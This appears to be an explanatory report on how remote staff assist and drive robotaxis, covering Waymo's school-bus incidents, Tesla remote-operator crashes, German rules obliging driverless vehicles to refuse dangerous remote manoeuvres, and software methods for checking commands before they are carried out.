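The NTSB's account is still preliminary. The board is investigating this case together with similar ones in Austin, including an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. It intends to issue safety recommendations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027.

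### Cars that passed buses on their own

Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before this, in at least some cases because of a software fault. According to NHTSA, a car in Atlanta in September 2025 came out of a side street beside a stopped bus, drove past its crossing arm near children getting off, turned left across the front of the bus and passed the stop arm on the other side. The agency opened an investigation in October.

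Waymo described a cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had detected a school bus and stopped, or begun to stop, then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the company finished updating them on 17 November 2025.

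Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by then, five of them after a 5 November letter from Waymo about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars in those five cases may not have had the update yet, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. In one of the district's cases, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road, WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools when children were arriving and leaving, but Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

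The January incident happened after the update, which could not have prevented it. The car stayed where it was, as the new software was designed to make it do, until a person told it there was no reason to stay.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. Neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published how many of the later incidents involved a remote agent. A passer-by cannot tell, because a car that has misjudged the bus looks the same as one that has received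 a wrong answer from an agent. The two failures need different remedies, because new driving software would do little about a badly worded question or an agent who answers too quickly.

### Tesla's remote drivers

According to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*, Tesla's remote staff may take over a car only as a last resort and only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

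The earliest known crash happened in Austin in July 2025. A robotaxi had stopped on the right side of a street and would not move, so the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* lists one minor injury. There were no passengers, so the injured person was probably the monitor.

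In January 2026, also in Austin, a monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator took over while the car was stationary, drove straight on and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front left wing and tyre. Tesla's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) to NHTSA gives the time as 03:44, so the street was probably dark, and the weather as clear.

In the Houston crash of May 2026, the car left a dead-end road for a grassy slope while remote staff were trying to get it out, and it hit a hidden tree stump as they kept trying. Nobody was hurt. Tesla's wording leaves some doubt about who was steering. The company wrote that the automated driving system was "being supported remotely" and called the person a remote assistance operator, but it also entered the driver type as "Remote", which Electrek says it had never done before.

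*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analysis of NHTSA's crash data published on 24 November, counts five crashes in which a Tesla remote operator was driving, three of them since the company began removing safety monitors on 22 January 2026. The two crashes not described above must be recent. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) says Tesla's reports for mid-June to mid-July contain only two crashes, both with the Tesla stationary. In four of the five remote-operator crashes, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself, and in the fifth Tesla gave no reason for the takeover. The fence, barricade and stump crashes all began with a stopped car, so the unexplained takeover is probably one of the two newest.

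Connection delay is an obvious suspect, but it doesn't explain much at these speeds. Tesla gave the senator no figure for its delay. With Motional's total of 0.38 seconds, a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 7 m/s², an operator driving at 9 mph (4 m/s) needs

4 × 1.38 + 4² ÷ (2 × 7) = 6.7 m

to stop. A driver in the seat with the same reaction time needs 5.1 m. The delay therefore costs about a metre and a half, and a barricade is normally visible from much further away than that, even under street lights. The operator more likely overlooked it or misjudged the car's width. The damage to one front corner fits a misjudged gap, which is an easy mistake for somebody who cannot see the car's edges.

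Waymo's event response staff have a much more limited tool, which lets them move a stuck car forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, to get it out of a traffic lane. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had ever used it outside training, according to Electrek. The low speed would limit the damage but would not have prevented the Houston crash, which happened at 2 mph.

### What the cars had detected

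It is tempting to read the Tesla crashes as cases in which a person overruled a car that had correctly stopped for an obstacle. The public record doesn't support that reading:

| Case | What is known about the car's sensing | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| School bus, Austin | The car stopped and asked about a school bus | Whether the software had detected the lights or stop arms, and what the agent saw |
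| Fence, Austin | The car had stopped and would not proceed | Why it had stopped, and whether it detected the fence |
| Barricade, Austin | The car was stationary when the operator took over | Whether it had stopped because of the barricade |
| Stump, Houston | The car had stopped at a dead end | Whether it detected the stump at any point |

The fence is the least likely of the three objects to have made the Tesla stop. It stood beyond a kerb, and the car reached it only because the operator turned left. The software may have detected the fence, but a car doesn't need to stop for a fence off to the side.

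It is unclear whether the car had stopped for the barricade. If it had, a system that kept checking the operator's inputs could have prevented the operator from hitting the barricade. If the car had stopped for another reason and its software had missed the barricade, the same check would have found nothing wrong.

The operator and the software probably both missed the stump because these cars rely on cameras, and grass may hide a stump from both of them. Electrek suggests that ultrasonic sensors and radar could have helped with some of the small objects that Tesla's cars have hit while driving themselves, and they may have helped here too.

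Tesla also hasn't disclosed whether automatic emergency braking or any other collision check remains active while a remote operator drives. If one was active in these crashes, it failed or did not classify the objects as obstacles. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that safety monitors were behind the wheel in both Austin crashes, where they would have had a direct view and a brake pedal, but the published accounts don't mention any attempt to stop the car.

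### How often remote staff help

Senator Markey asked seven companies how many remote sessions they had per mile or per trip, and in what share of those sessions a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. None gave a figure. TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage* reports that Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential and that Tesla omitted the question from its reply. Aurora, which operates driverless lorries, answered that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility also wrote that such numbers are not comparable between companies and could mislead.

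May Mobility raises a reasonable concern that companies' figures may not be comparable. One company might count every request from a car as a session, while another might count only those in which somebody drew a new path. But a shared definition would solve that problem, so it doesn't justify withholding the figures.

Motional came closest to an answer. It said in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether remote interactions have become less frequent. They do suggest that judging whether something is in a car's way has become a much smaller part of the remote workers' job, at least at Motional.

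Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit. The 70 or so agents on duty in February 2026 supported more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo. If every agent worked on requests without a pause, the time available for each ride would be at most

70 × 168 hours × 60 ÷ 400,000 = 1.8 minutes

If each request takes 30 seconds, that is enough for three or four requests per ride. The true number could be a hundredth as large, because agents also spend time waiting and some of the 70 are on the event response team.

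### Why nobody outside the companies can calculate an error rate

Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That would be true however good the operators were, because companies file these reports only after crashes. Five crashes would be one in ten takeovers if Tesla's operators had taken control 50 times, but one in a thousand if they had done so 5,000 times. Tesla has published nothing that rules out either rate.

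The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla withheld its crash descriptions until May 2026, so the public could not see that a remote operator had been driving in the fence and barricade crashes. A search of NHTSA's data by type of driver still misses the barricade crash because Tesla entered "None" in that field. Motorhead found two such omissions among the five crashes, and Tesla reported that the automated system was engaged in all five.

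Records are even sparser for remote assistance. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, but Waymo says its remote staff don't drive. A crash caused by a remote worker's wrong answer would be recorded as an ADS crash, and the Austin incident does not belong in the crash data because nobody crashed. The public knows about it because Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car. Illegal passing is also so common that one more car attracts little attention. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey estimate of about 39.3 million violations in a year.

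The senator also asked for every crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional reported none. Aurora and May Mobility answered that their remote staff only advise and the ADS makes the driving decisions. May Mobility also referred the senator to NHTSA's crash data. But advice can still lead to a mistake, as it did in Austin, where the ADS was also making the driving decisions and drove past the bus because of what the agent had told it.

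The companies could work out much of this themselves. Aurora records each session from the moment a specialist opens the software, and May Mobility records its agents' screens and reviews past sessions for ones the agents could have handled better. But counting sessions would not show how often an operator answers "clear" when something is in the way, which is the figure required for the stopping rule. Someone would have to review a random sample of sessions, including uneventful ones, and establish what was actually on the road each time.

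## When must a driverless vehicle refuse a remote instruction?

Under German law, a driverless vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre set by its remote supervisor if the manoeuvre would endanger people. American companies describe similar behaviour, but as a feature of their own designs. For remote driving, the German rules instead rely mainly on the judgement of the remote person, who is then the driver.

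### The German rule

The rule is section 1e(2) no. 5 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, published with amendments up to May 2026 as Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). It applies to vehicles that drive themselves within an approved operating area. Each vehicle has a *technical supervisor*, a remote assistant who can switch off the driving function and approve or specify manoeuvres, but doesn't steer.

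Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the only way past it crosses a solid white line. Under no. 3, a vehicle that can continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself in a minimal risk condition. Under no. 4, it must then propose a way to continue, such as crossing the line, and send the supervisor enough data to judge the proposal. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are sufficient to judge it and it doesn't endanger road safety. The vehicle then carries it out by itself.

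The supervisor may also set a different manoeuvre. Under no. 5, the vehicle must check that manoeuvre and, if it would endanger people, refuse it and enter a minimal risk condition. For a vehicle already standing behind the lorry, that usually means staying where it is. If the only concern is a possible breach of traffic law, the vehicle must instead stop and contact the supervisor.

Section 1e(3) lets manufacturers rely more heavily on the supervisor when the vehicle cannot handle a situation alone. The vehicle then only has to request a manoeuvre in good time and carry it out. But this relaxes only nos. 1 to 4, so the vehicle must still check any manoeuvre the supervisor sets.

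Read literally, no. 5 does not cover the vehicle's own proposals. If a pedestrian steps out after the vehicle has proposed crossing the line but before the supervisor releases the manoeuvre, the vehicle must still avoid them, because no. 2 separately requires a system for preventing accidents.

### How much danger is enough?

The Act does not specify how likely an injury must be before a manoeuvre "would endanger" somebody. Nearly every manoeuvre carries some risk, so a vehicle that refused at the slightest chance of harm would almost never move. The manufacturer therefore has to set a threshold, and could use the stopping rule from the worked example. In that example, a 5% chance of an obstacle remained after the operator reported "clear". If the obstacle might be a person, that chance is far too high and the vehicle should refuse.

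No. 5, though, depends on whether the manoeuvre would endanger somebody, not just on whether the vehicle has detected a person. If the vehicle has classified a cardboard figure as a person, driving straight at it would, by the vehicle's estimate, endanger somebody. Passing it at walking pace with two metres to spare would endanger nobody, even if the figure were a real person. A supervisor who disagrees with the sensors can therefore often get the vehicle moving by choosing a path that is safe whether or not the detection is correct.

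If no such path exists, the vehicle's estimate prevails. No. 5 makes no exception for a supervisor who is certain the alarm is false.

### People, property and missed detections

No. 5 protects people taking part in traffic and people who are not involved, but it doesn't name passengers. However, the Act's definition of a minimal risk condition refers to passengers and "other" road users, which implies that passengers are road users too.

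No. 5 does not cover property or animals, so it would not require an empty vehicle to refuse if a supervisor sent it through a row of plastic bollards. It may still apply when the vehicle carries passengers, because hitting anything solid may injure them. The regulation on approving and operating these vehicles, Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), also requires the vehicle to detect animals and objects as well as people, weigh the risks to everything the law protects, and brake or swerve accordingly. A vehicle ordered towards the bollards should therefore avoid them, though it need not enter a minimal risk condition afterwards.

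Leaving property out of no. 5 also has an advantage, because a refusal rule that covered property could stop a supervisor from sending a trapped vehicle through a level-crossing barrier.

A more serious limit is that the vehicle can refuse only because of people it has detected. If a child is hidden behind a parked van, the manoeuvre passes the check. The regulation requires state-of-the-art detection, which can still miss people. The supervisor must also consider road safety, which provides a second check, but the supervisor relies on data from the vehicle and so may miss the same hazards.

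### When the supervisor answers a question

No. 5 offers even less protection when the supervisor sends a wrong answer instead of a dangerous manoeuvre, as the remote agent did in the Austin school bus case. The Act allows the supervisor to switch the vehicle off and to release or set manoeuvres, and answering a factual question is not one of these powers. If a supervisor wrongly tells the vehicle that a school bus has no active signals, the vehicle plans its next manoeuvre itself, so there is no supervisor-set manoeuvre for it to check under no. 5.

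Under no. 2, the vehicle must still obey traffic law, but it would apply the law to a false description of the street. Its accident-prevention system would still react to a child it detected in the road, but would not make the vehicle wait for a child about to step out from behind the bus.

Section 1g covers such answers only by requiring records of them. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company running it, must store the commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside. The keeper must also store data whenever the supervisor intervenes and in conflict situations, including near misses. These records would help an investigator find a wrong answer afterwards. The list of required data has no separate entry for refusals, so a keeper would have to work out from other entries how often the vehicle had rejected its supervisors' instructions.

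A manufacturer could go further than the Act requires. It could treat any answer that removes the vehicle's reason for waiting as a proceed command, and check the resulting manoeuvre against how the software had described the scene before the answer arrived. In Austin, this would have helped only if the software had detected the bus's lights or stop arms.

### Stop commands, lost links and intruders

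The vehicle is not similarly allowed to refuse a stop command, which usually does less harm if it is wrong. Under no. 8, the supervisor or a passenger must be able to switch off the driving function at any time. The vehicle must then reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so it still selects where to stop and can, for example, clear a level crossing first.

No. 10 requires the vehicle to have a sufficiently stable radio link that is protected against intruders, and to enter a minimal risk condition if the link fails or somebody gains unauthorised access. Before operating in an area, the keeper must also show that the supervisor can switch the vehicle off and release manoeuvres there at any time. A tunnel without reception could therefore prevent a route from being approved.

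One weakness of this fallback is that a mobile network failure affects every vehicle in the area at once. Even if each vehicle stops correctly, together they may block a street that an ambulance needs. No. 10 does not deal with this, though the definition of a minimal risk condition requires each vehicle to take the traffic situation into account.

The other difficulty is recognising an intruder. An intruder with a supervisor's stolen login may look like an authorised user, so the link appears to be in order. No. 5 still helps, because the vehicle has to judge the manoeuvre rather than the sender. It would refuse an order to drive at a pedestrian it had detected. But the intruder could stop one vehicle after another, because the vehicles have to obey every command to switch off.

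### When the remote person is the driver

Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) is a separate regulation that has covered remote driving on German roads since 1 December 2025. It is a trial that expires at the end of November 2030. Under section 3(2), the remote operator counts as the vehicle's driver while they control it or should be controlling it. They must be in Germany, may drive only one vehicle at a time and may not exceed 80 km/h.

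The English version of the draft *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, 2024) gives the ministry's reasons for a separate set of rules. The existing rules assumed that a driverless system handles the driving, so they did not fit a vehicle driven remotely by a human.

| Situation | Driverless vehicle with a supervisor | Remotely driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
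| Who drives | The ADS | The remote person |
| Order that would endanger people | The vehicle must refuse | No general duty to refuse, but emergency braking must be fitted |
| Stop command | Supervisor or passenger can switch the ADS off | Remote driver and passengers each have an emergency switch |
| Lost link or detected intruder | Minimal risk condition | Minimal risk condition |
| Inattentive remote person | Nobody has to watch continuously | Warning, then minimal risk condition |

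Most safeguards for remote driving concern the driver and the equipment. The driver logs in with a personal key and takes a breath test for alcohol before the shift. The control station continuously checks that the driver is present and attentive. If the driver leaves or doesn't react to warnings, the vehicle must stop. The vehicle and the station must also authenticate each other and encrypt their connection. These safeguards make a bad command less likely, but a sober, attentive driver can still steer towards a person they have not noticed.

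The vehicle must have an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system that meets the UN rules and is functionally separate from the system that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The regulation does not expressly require AEB to stay active during remote driving, and it does not give AEB priority over the driver. However, the vehicle must still meet the UN rules after the remote-driving equipment is installed, and Regulation 152 restricts switching AEB off, so AEB should normally be active in cars and vans.

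Regulation 152 lets the driver cancel automatic emergency braking, for example by pressing the accelerator to the floor. A remote driver may be able to do the same, because they are legally the driver and have pedals. The case for allowing this is weaker than in an ordinary car, because the remote driver sees the road only on a screen and does not feel the car slow down, although their pedals and wheel must convey brake pressure and steering resistance.

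AEB would also do little to prevent the kind of crash Tesla's remote drivers have had, because Regulation 152 covers vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, not fences and barricades. Two other German requirements might have been more useful. The display must cover at least 210 degrees horizontally for cars and vans, and it must show the vehicle's outline if the driver cannot otherwise see its edges clearly. A driver who can see that outline is less likely to misjudge a gap.

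### Slow links and broken links

The German regulation sets a limit of 0.2 seconds for the total delay, from the camera to the driver's screen and from the driver's controls back to the vehicle. The connection may be slower than that, but the vehicle then has to travel more slowly too. The permitted speed is the one at which the vehicle covers no more ground during the longer delay than it would have covered in 0.2 seconds:

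adapted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ delay

At 80 km/h and a delay of 0.25 seconds, the adapted speed is 64 km/h. If the delay is still 0.25 seconds when the vehicle reaches 64 km/h, the system repeats the calculation from there and arrives at 51 km/h, then 41. A link that stays slow therefore brings the vehicle down step by step towards a crawl. With Motional's total delay of 0.38 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h would have to slow to 26 km/h at the first step. (Motional's staff only give advice, so the limit would not apply to them.)

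The system calculates and displays the speed, but the driver has to slow down. If the link fails completely, the vehicle must detect this and reach a minimal risk condition without endangering others. Remote driving may resume only after somebody has found and fixed the cause.

The emergency stop is the hardest technical requirement in the regulation. The vehicle may be an ordinary car that cannot drive itself, and the regulation allows it to make this stop with less capable functions than an automated car has. But even with firm braking at 4 m/s², a car travelling at 80 km/h needs 62 m to stop, and the road may bend within that distance. The car must therefore steer itself for nearly six seconds. Approval authorities will have to decide whether a simple lane-keeping function is good enough to do this.

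The ministry based the regulation on a clause that permits experiments only if the rules prevent risks to road safety. *Germany*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, questions whether remote driving meets this condition, given the delays and possible transmission errors. The conference of German transport ministers had already called the legal basis unsuitable in October 2024. Treating the remote person as an ordinary driver also creates practical problems, such as who puts out a warning triangle when the driver is in a control centre.

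The two sets of rules can apply to the same vehicle on one journey. The ministry's draft gives the example of a remote driver taking over when a driverless vehicle reaches the edge of its operating area. A vehicle with the necessary approvals for both might refuse a supervisor's manoeuvre and later make the same movement under a remote driver. No. 5 would no longer apply, because a person would be driving. Protection against dangerous orders would then depend on AEB and how well the remote driver could see.

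### What the American companies promise

Waymo's design resembles the German rule for supervised vehicles. According to Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026 to Senator Markey, remote agents give advice only when the automated driving system (ADS) requests it, and the ADS can use or reject that advice. The ADS keeps driving while it waits and resolves the vast majority of these requests before an agent answers. Waymo also wrote that the ADS is designed to refuse unsafe paths and that the company tests this with every software release. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

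At a Senate hearing that month, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, called an agent's guidance "just one additional input" (Tangermann, 2026, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*). That description fits a suggested path, which the car can compare with its own view of the road. It fits less well when the car asks a question it cannot answer from its own data. In Austin, the agent's answer appears to have decided what the car did.

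Waymo's tool for moving stuck cars at 2 mph is meant only to get a stopped car from the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road fully onto the shoulder. When Waymo described the tool in its letter, it had not been used outside training. At 2 mph, a car covers 15 m in about 17 seconds, which is much faster than waiting for a tow truck. Waymo writes that the agent prompts the car to move, but does not explain whether the ADS can refuse the prompt. This matters because a person might be standing in front of the car after a breakdown.

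The other companies' replies show how far they share this approach:

| Company | What remote staff can do | Response to an unsafe instruction | If the link fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths, prompt a 2 mph move | ADS can reject it | Drives on to a suitable place and pulls over |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Acts only if it can find a safe way | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
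| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres or approve the vehicle's proposals | ADS can reject, adjust or delay it | Not described |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another | Does not proceed if an object is in the path | Controlled stop |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | ADS overrides it | Comes to a safe state |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | ADS does not act on it | Can pull over by itself |
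| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Limits on speed and acceleration | Not described |

Motional's procedure is the closest to the German one. The car stops and sends a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another. The ADS checks the car's surroundings again when the car starts to move, by which time the agent's picture may be out of date. If the agent cannot resolve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

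May Mobility's system is meant to block expired commands as well as unauthorised ones. An expiry time is a crude test, since a street can change in a second, but it prevents the vehicle from acting on an approval that arrives long after the agent looked at the scene.

Tesla's reply differs from the rest because its staff can drive the car remotely. Under what the company calls a "safety envelope", direct control can begin only when the car is stationary and the ADS grants access, and the system checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts a command. The checks Tesla describes do not include one for obstacles in the car's path. Tesla may have such a check and have left it out of its letter, though three low-speed crashes give reason to doubt how well it works.

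Tesla's public statements are also hard to reconcile. According to Tangermann, Tesla vice president Lars Moravy told senators at the February hearing that the controls for going, stopping and steering "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". Seven weeks later, the company told Senator Markey that remote staff may take direct control as a last resort. Moravy was talking about protection against hackers and may have meant that outsiders cannot reach the controls without going through Tesla's software. Even so, his answer left out the fact that Tesla's staff can drive the cars remotely.

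All seven companies authenticate their remote staff or restrict their access in some other way, and several use two or more forms of authentication. Waymo also limits each agent's account to the tasks that agent is certified to do. This guards against unqualified staff as well as hackers, since an agent trained only to check whether a car is empty cannot send it a path.

These are still companies' descriptions of how their systems should work. Waymo had its remote assistance programme audited by the testing organisation TÜV SÜD in 2025. By the company's account, the audit covered training, daily operations and whether the work counted as assistance or driving. It did not measure how often the cars reject bad advice. A regulator could measure this by having agents send unsafe suggestions on a closed track and counting how many the cars carry out. The trial should include false answers as well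 as unsafe paths.

### What other rules require

American companies are largely developing these limits themselves. Senator Markey's office (2026) found that they decide for themselves how much delay is safe, and announced a bill with standards for delay, the location and qualifications of remote staff, and reporting. That list does not include a duty to refuse dangerous instructions. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the senator also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. Zoox already operates under a federal exemption that expressly permits its remote guidance and sets conditions on training and reporting.

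California regulates remote assistants. In its letter, Zoox cites section 227.38(f) of the state's rules as a source of its training requirements, and Nuro reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. Training should reduce wrong instructions, but the car still needs a way to handle those that remain.

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It allows a "remote intervention operator" to help a vehicle, but the ADS must do all the driving. The German Act accepts approval under this regulation in place of German approval, but its own technical requirements are a separate condition. A vehicle with EU approval must therefore still be able to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre before it can operate in Germany.

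Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. It can still meet this test if a remote assistant answers occasional questions, but not if a remote employee watches it, ready to brake, even if that would make it safer. The Act leaves the detailed duties of companies that run vehicles without a responsible person on board to a licensing scheme under later regulations.

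The new UN rules on automated driving do not settle when a vehicle must refuse a remote instruction either, because the drafting group left remote assistance for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The group's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (UNECE, 2026) is meant to explain the requirements without adding obligations, so it cannot create a duty to refuse. Countries that want such a duty before the UN returns to the subject will have to write their own, as Germany did.

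A British proposal from April 2026 covers instructions from "road safety agents", such as an order to pull over, give way or avoid a particular road. The ADS needs a strategy for detecting and following these instructions, and the manufacturer may use remote staff for this or let the agent drive the vehicle. The instructions may come as lights, sirens, written signs or spoken messages, none of which carries a cryptographic key. A remote assistant may be able to tell a police officer from an impostor in a yellow vest, but only by looking through the vehicle's cameras. If the assistant gets it wrong, only the vehicle's own check for danger still protects people in its path.

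## How can software check a command before carrying it out?

German law requires a supervised driverless vehicle to refuse dangerous manoeuvres, so the vehicle needs software to identify them. Engineers usually place a checker between the incoming command and the vehicle's controls. The checker uses the command, the vehicle's speed and the objects its sensors have detected to predict where the vehicle and those objects will be a moment later. The vehicle then carries out the command or a weaker version of it, or refuses it.

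### The stopping-distance check

A command can be dangerous well before it causes a collision, because it may leave the vehicle too fast and too close to stop. The simplest check therefore tests whether the vehicle could still stop after carrying out the command:

h = d − v² ÷ (2b) − m ≥ 0

Here d is the distance to the object in metres, v is the vehicle's speed in m/s, b is the deceleration it can reliably achieve in m/s², and m is the margin in metres that should remain once it has stopped. The middle term is the stopping distance, so h is the distance the vehicle has to spare.

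Suppose a car is moving at 5 m/s (18 km/h) towards a stationary object 6 m away. It can brake at 6 m/s² and should stop at least 1 m short. Before any command arrives,

h = 6 − 5² ÷ (2 × 6) − 1 = 2.92 m

A remote driver now commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for half a second. That would bring the car to 6 m/s and move it 2.75 m forward, leaving the object 3.25 m away:

h = 3.25 − 6² ÷ (2 × 6) − 1 = −0.75 m

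The command fails the check. If the car carried it out and then braked fully, it would stop only 0.25 m short of the object, having used up three quarters of the margin. The largest acceleration that passes is about 0.75 m/s², which brings h to zero at the end of the half-second. The checker can therefore refuse the command or reduce the acceleration to 0.75 m/s².

The answer is reliable only if the value of b is accurate. On ice, where the car might brake at 1.5 m/s², it needs 8.3 m to stop from 5 m/s and is already too close, whatever the operator commands. If the brakes also take 0.2 seconds to build up, the car travels another metre first, which the designers have to include in the margin.

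### Changing a command as little as possible

Under the plain check, the remote driver could accelerate at 0.75 m/s² for half a second, and the car would then have to brake at the full 6 m/s². A *control barrier function* can avoid such a jolt. It is a measure of safety, such as h, that the software keeps from falling below zero by limiting how quickly it may shrink. When the software decides in steps, the condition is

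h after the step ≥ (1 − α) × h now

where α is a fixed number above 0 and up to 1. Of all the commands that meet the condition, the software chooses the one closest to the operator's.

With α = 1, this is the same as the plain check, and the nearest permitted command is 0.75 m/s². With α = 0.5, h may lose at most half its value in each step, so it must still be at least 1.46 m after the half-second. The car then has to brake at about 2.1 m/s² straight away. A smaller α makes the car intervene earlier but more gently.

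In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) compared gentle and last-moment intervention in a racing simulator with 83 people recruited at their university. Everybody drove for five minutes unaided, then ten minutes in one of three groups, then five minutes unaided again. In the middle session, 29 people had a filter that made the smallest sufficient change to their steering, throttle and brake. Another 29 had a filter that did nothing until the last moment and then took over completely, and 25 had no help. The participants knew only that they might receive assistance.

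The gentle filter was active for 30.3% of the driving time and the last-moment filter for 19.7%, but the gentle filter changed the controls much less on average (0.184 against 0.305, on a scale from −1 to 1). Drivers using the gentle filter felt significantly more in control and more satisfied. They also left the track significantly less often than drivers without help. But the two filters did not differ significantly in safety, and neither significantly reduced collisions with the other car.

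The experiment therefore supports gentle intervention mainly because drivers prefer it. This preference matters for a driver in the seat, who may switch off a system that keeps abruptly overriding the steering, and perhaps for a remote driver, but hardly for a remote assistant who sends a car one instruction and moves on to the next. Both filters also relied on a neural network trained for three weeks to estimate danger, so their good record does not prove that they are safe. Oh and colleagues warn that drivers may come to depend on the gentle filter after long use.

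### Safe distances behind a moving car

In traffic, the object ahead is often another car, which may brake at any moment. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance technology, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

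minimum distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − w² ÷ (2c)

The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop. It starts at speed v, responds after time ρ, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The last term is the distance the front car covers while it stops from speed w, braking no harder than c. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

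For two cars at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 m/s², the rule requires

7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 m

If the obstacle is stationary, the last term is zero. With the figures from the earlier example, the rule requires 5.75 m plus a 1 m margin, or 6.75 m in total. The car has 6 m, so it is 0.75 m short, as before.

A vehicle can apply the rule to any proceed command by predicting the gap the command would leave. If the gap would be too small, the vehicle refuses the command and brakes at b or harder. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as rules that are mathematically proven to prevent collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives such a proof for motion along the lane, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

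The theorem depends on its assumptions, and the one about c is easily violated. If the car in front runs into a stationary lorry, it stops far more abruptly than its brakes could stop it. To be safe even then, the rear car in the example would need a gap of almost 40 m instead of 26 m, and other drivers would keep moving into it. The rules also can't protect a car from a driver who breaks them, for instance by running into it from behind.

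### A simple controller that takes over

Nobody can prove in advance that a remote driver, or a large neural network, will always give safe commands. The *Simplex architecture* therefore pairs the unproven controller with a simple backup whose behaviour engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the backup when the vehicle is about to leave the safe region. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a fighter aircraft system whose backup is a fixed roll and pull-up. In a remotely driven car, the human would be the unproven controller, and the backup could be a simple braking routine.

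Given the command to accelerate at 2 m/s², a control barrier function with α = 1 would reduce the acceleration to 0.75 m/s², whereas a Simplex system would discard the command and brake. Switching is cruder, but the verified part can stay small. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the backup may drive worse because it only has to keep the vehicle safe and stable.

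A backup that has to steer around a bend is harder to verify than one that only brakes. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore verify the backup while the system is running rather than in advance. Before accepting a new command, the software works out a backup manoeuvre from the position the command would lead to, and checks that manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre fails the check, the system carries out the last one that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks flying groups of F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably did not collide. The method suits remote driving because a car that always has a checked stopping manoeuvre can also use it when the radio link fails.

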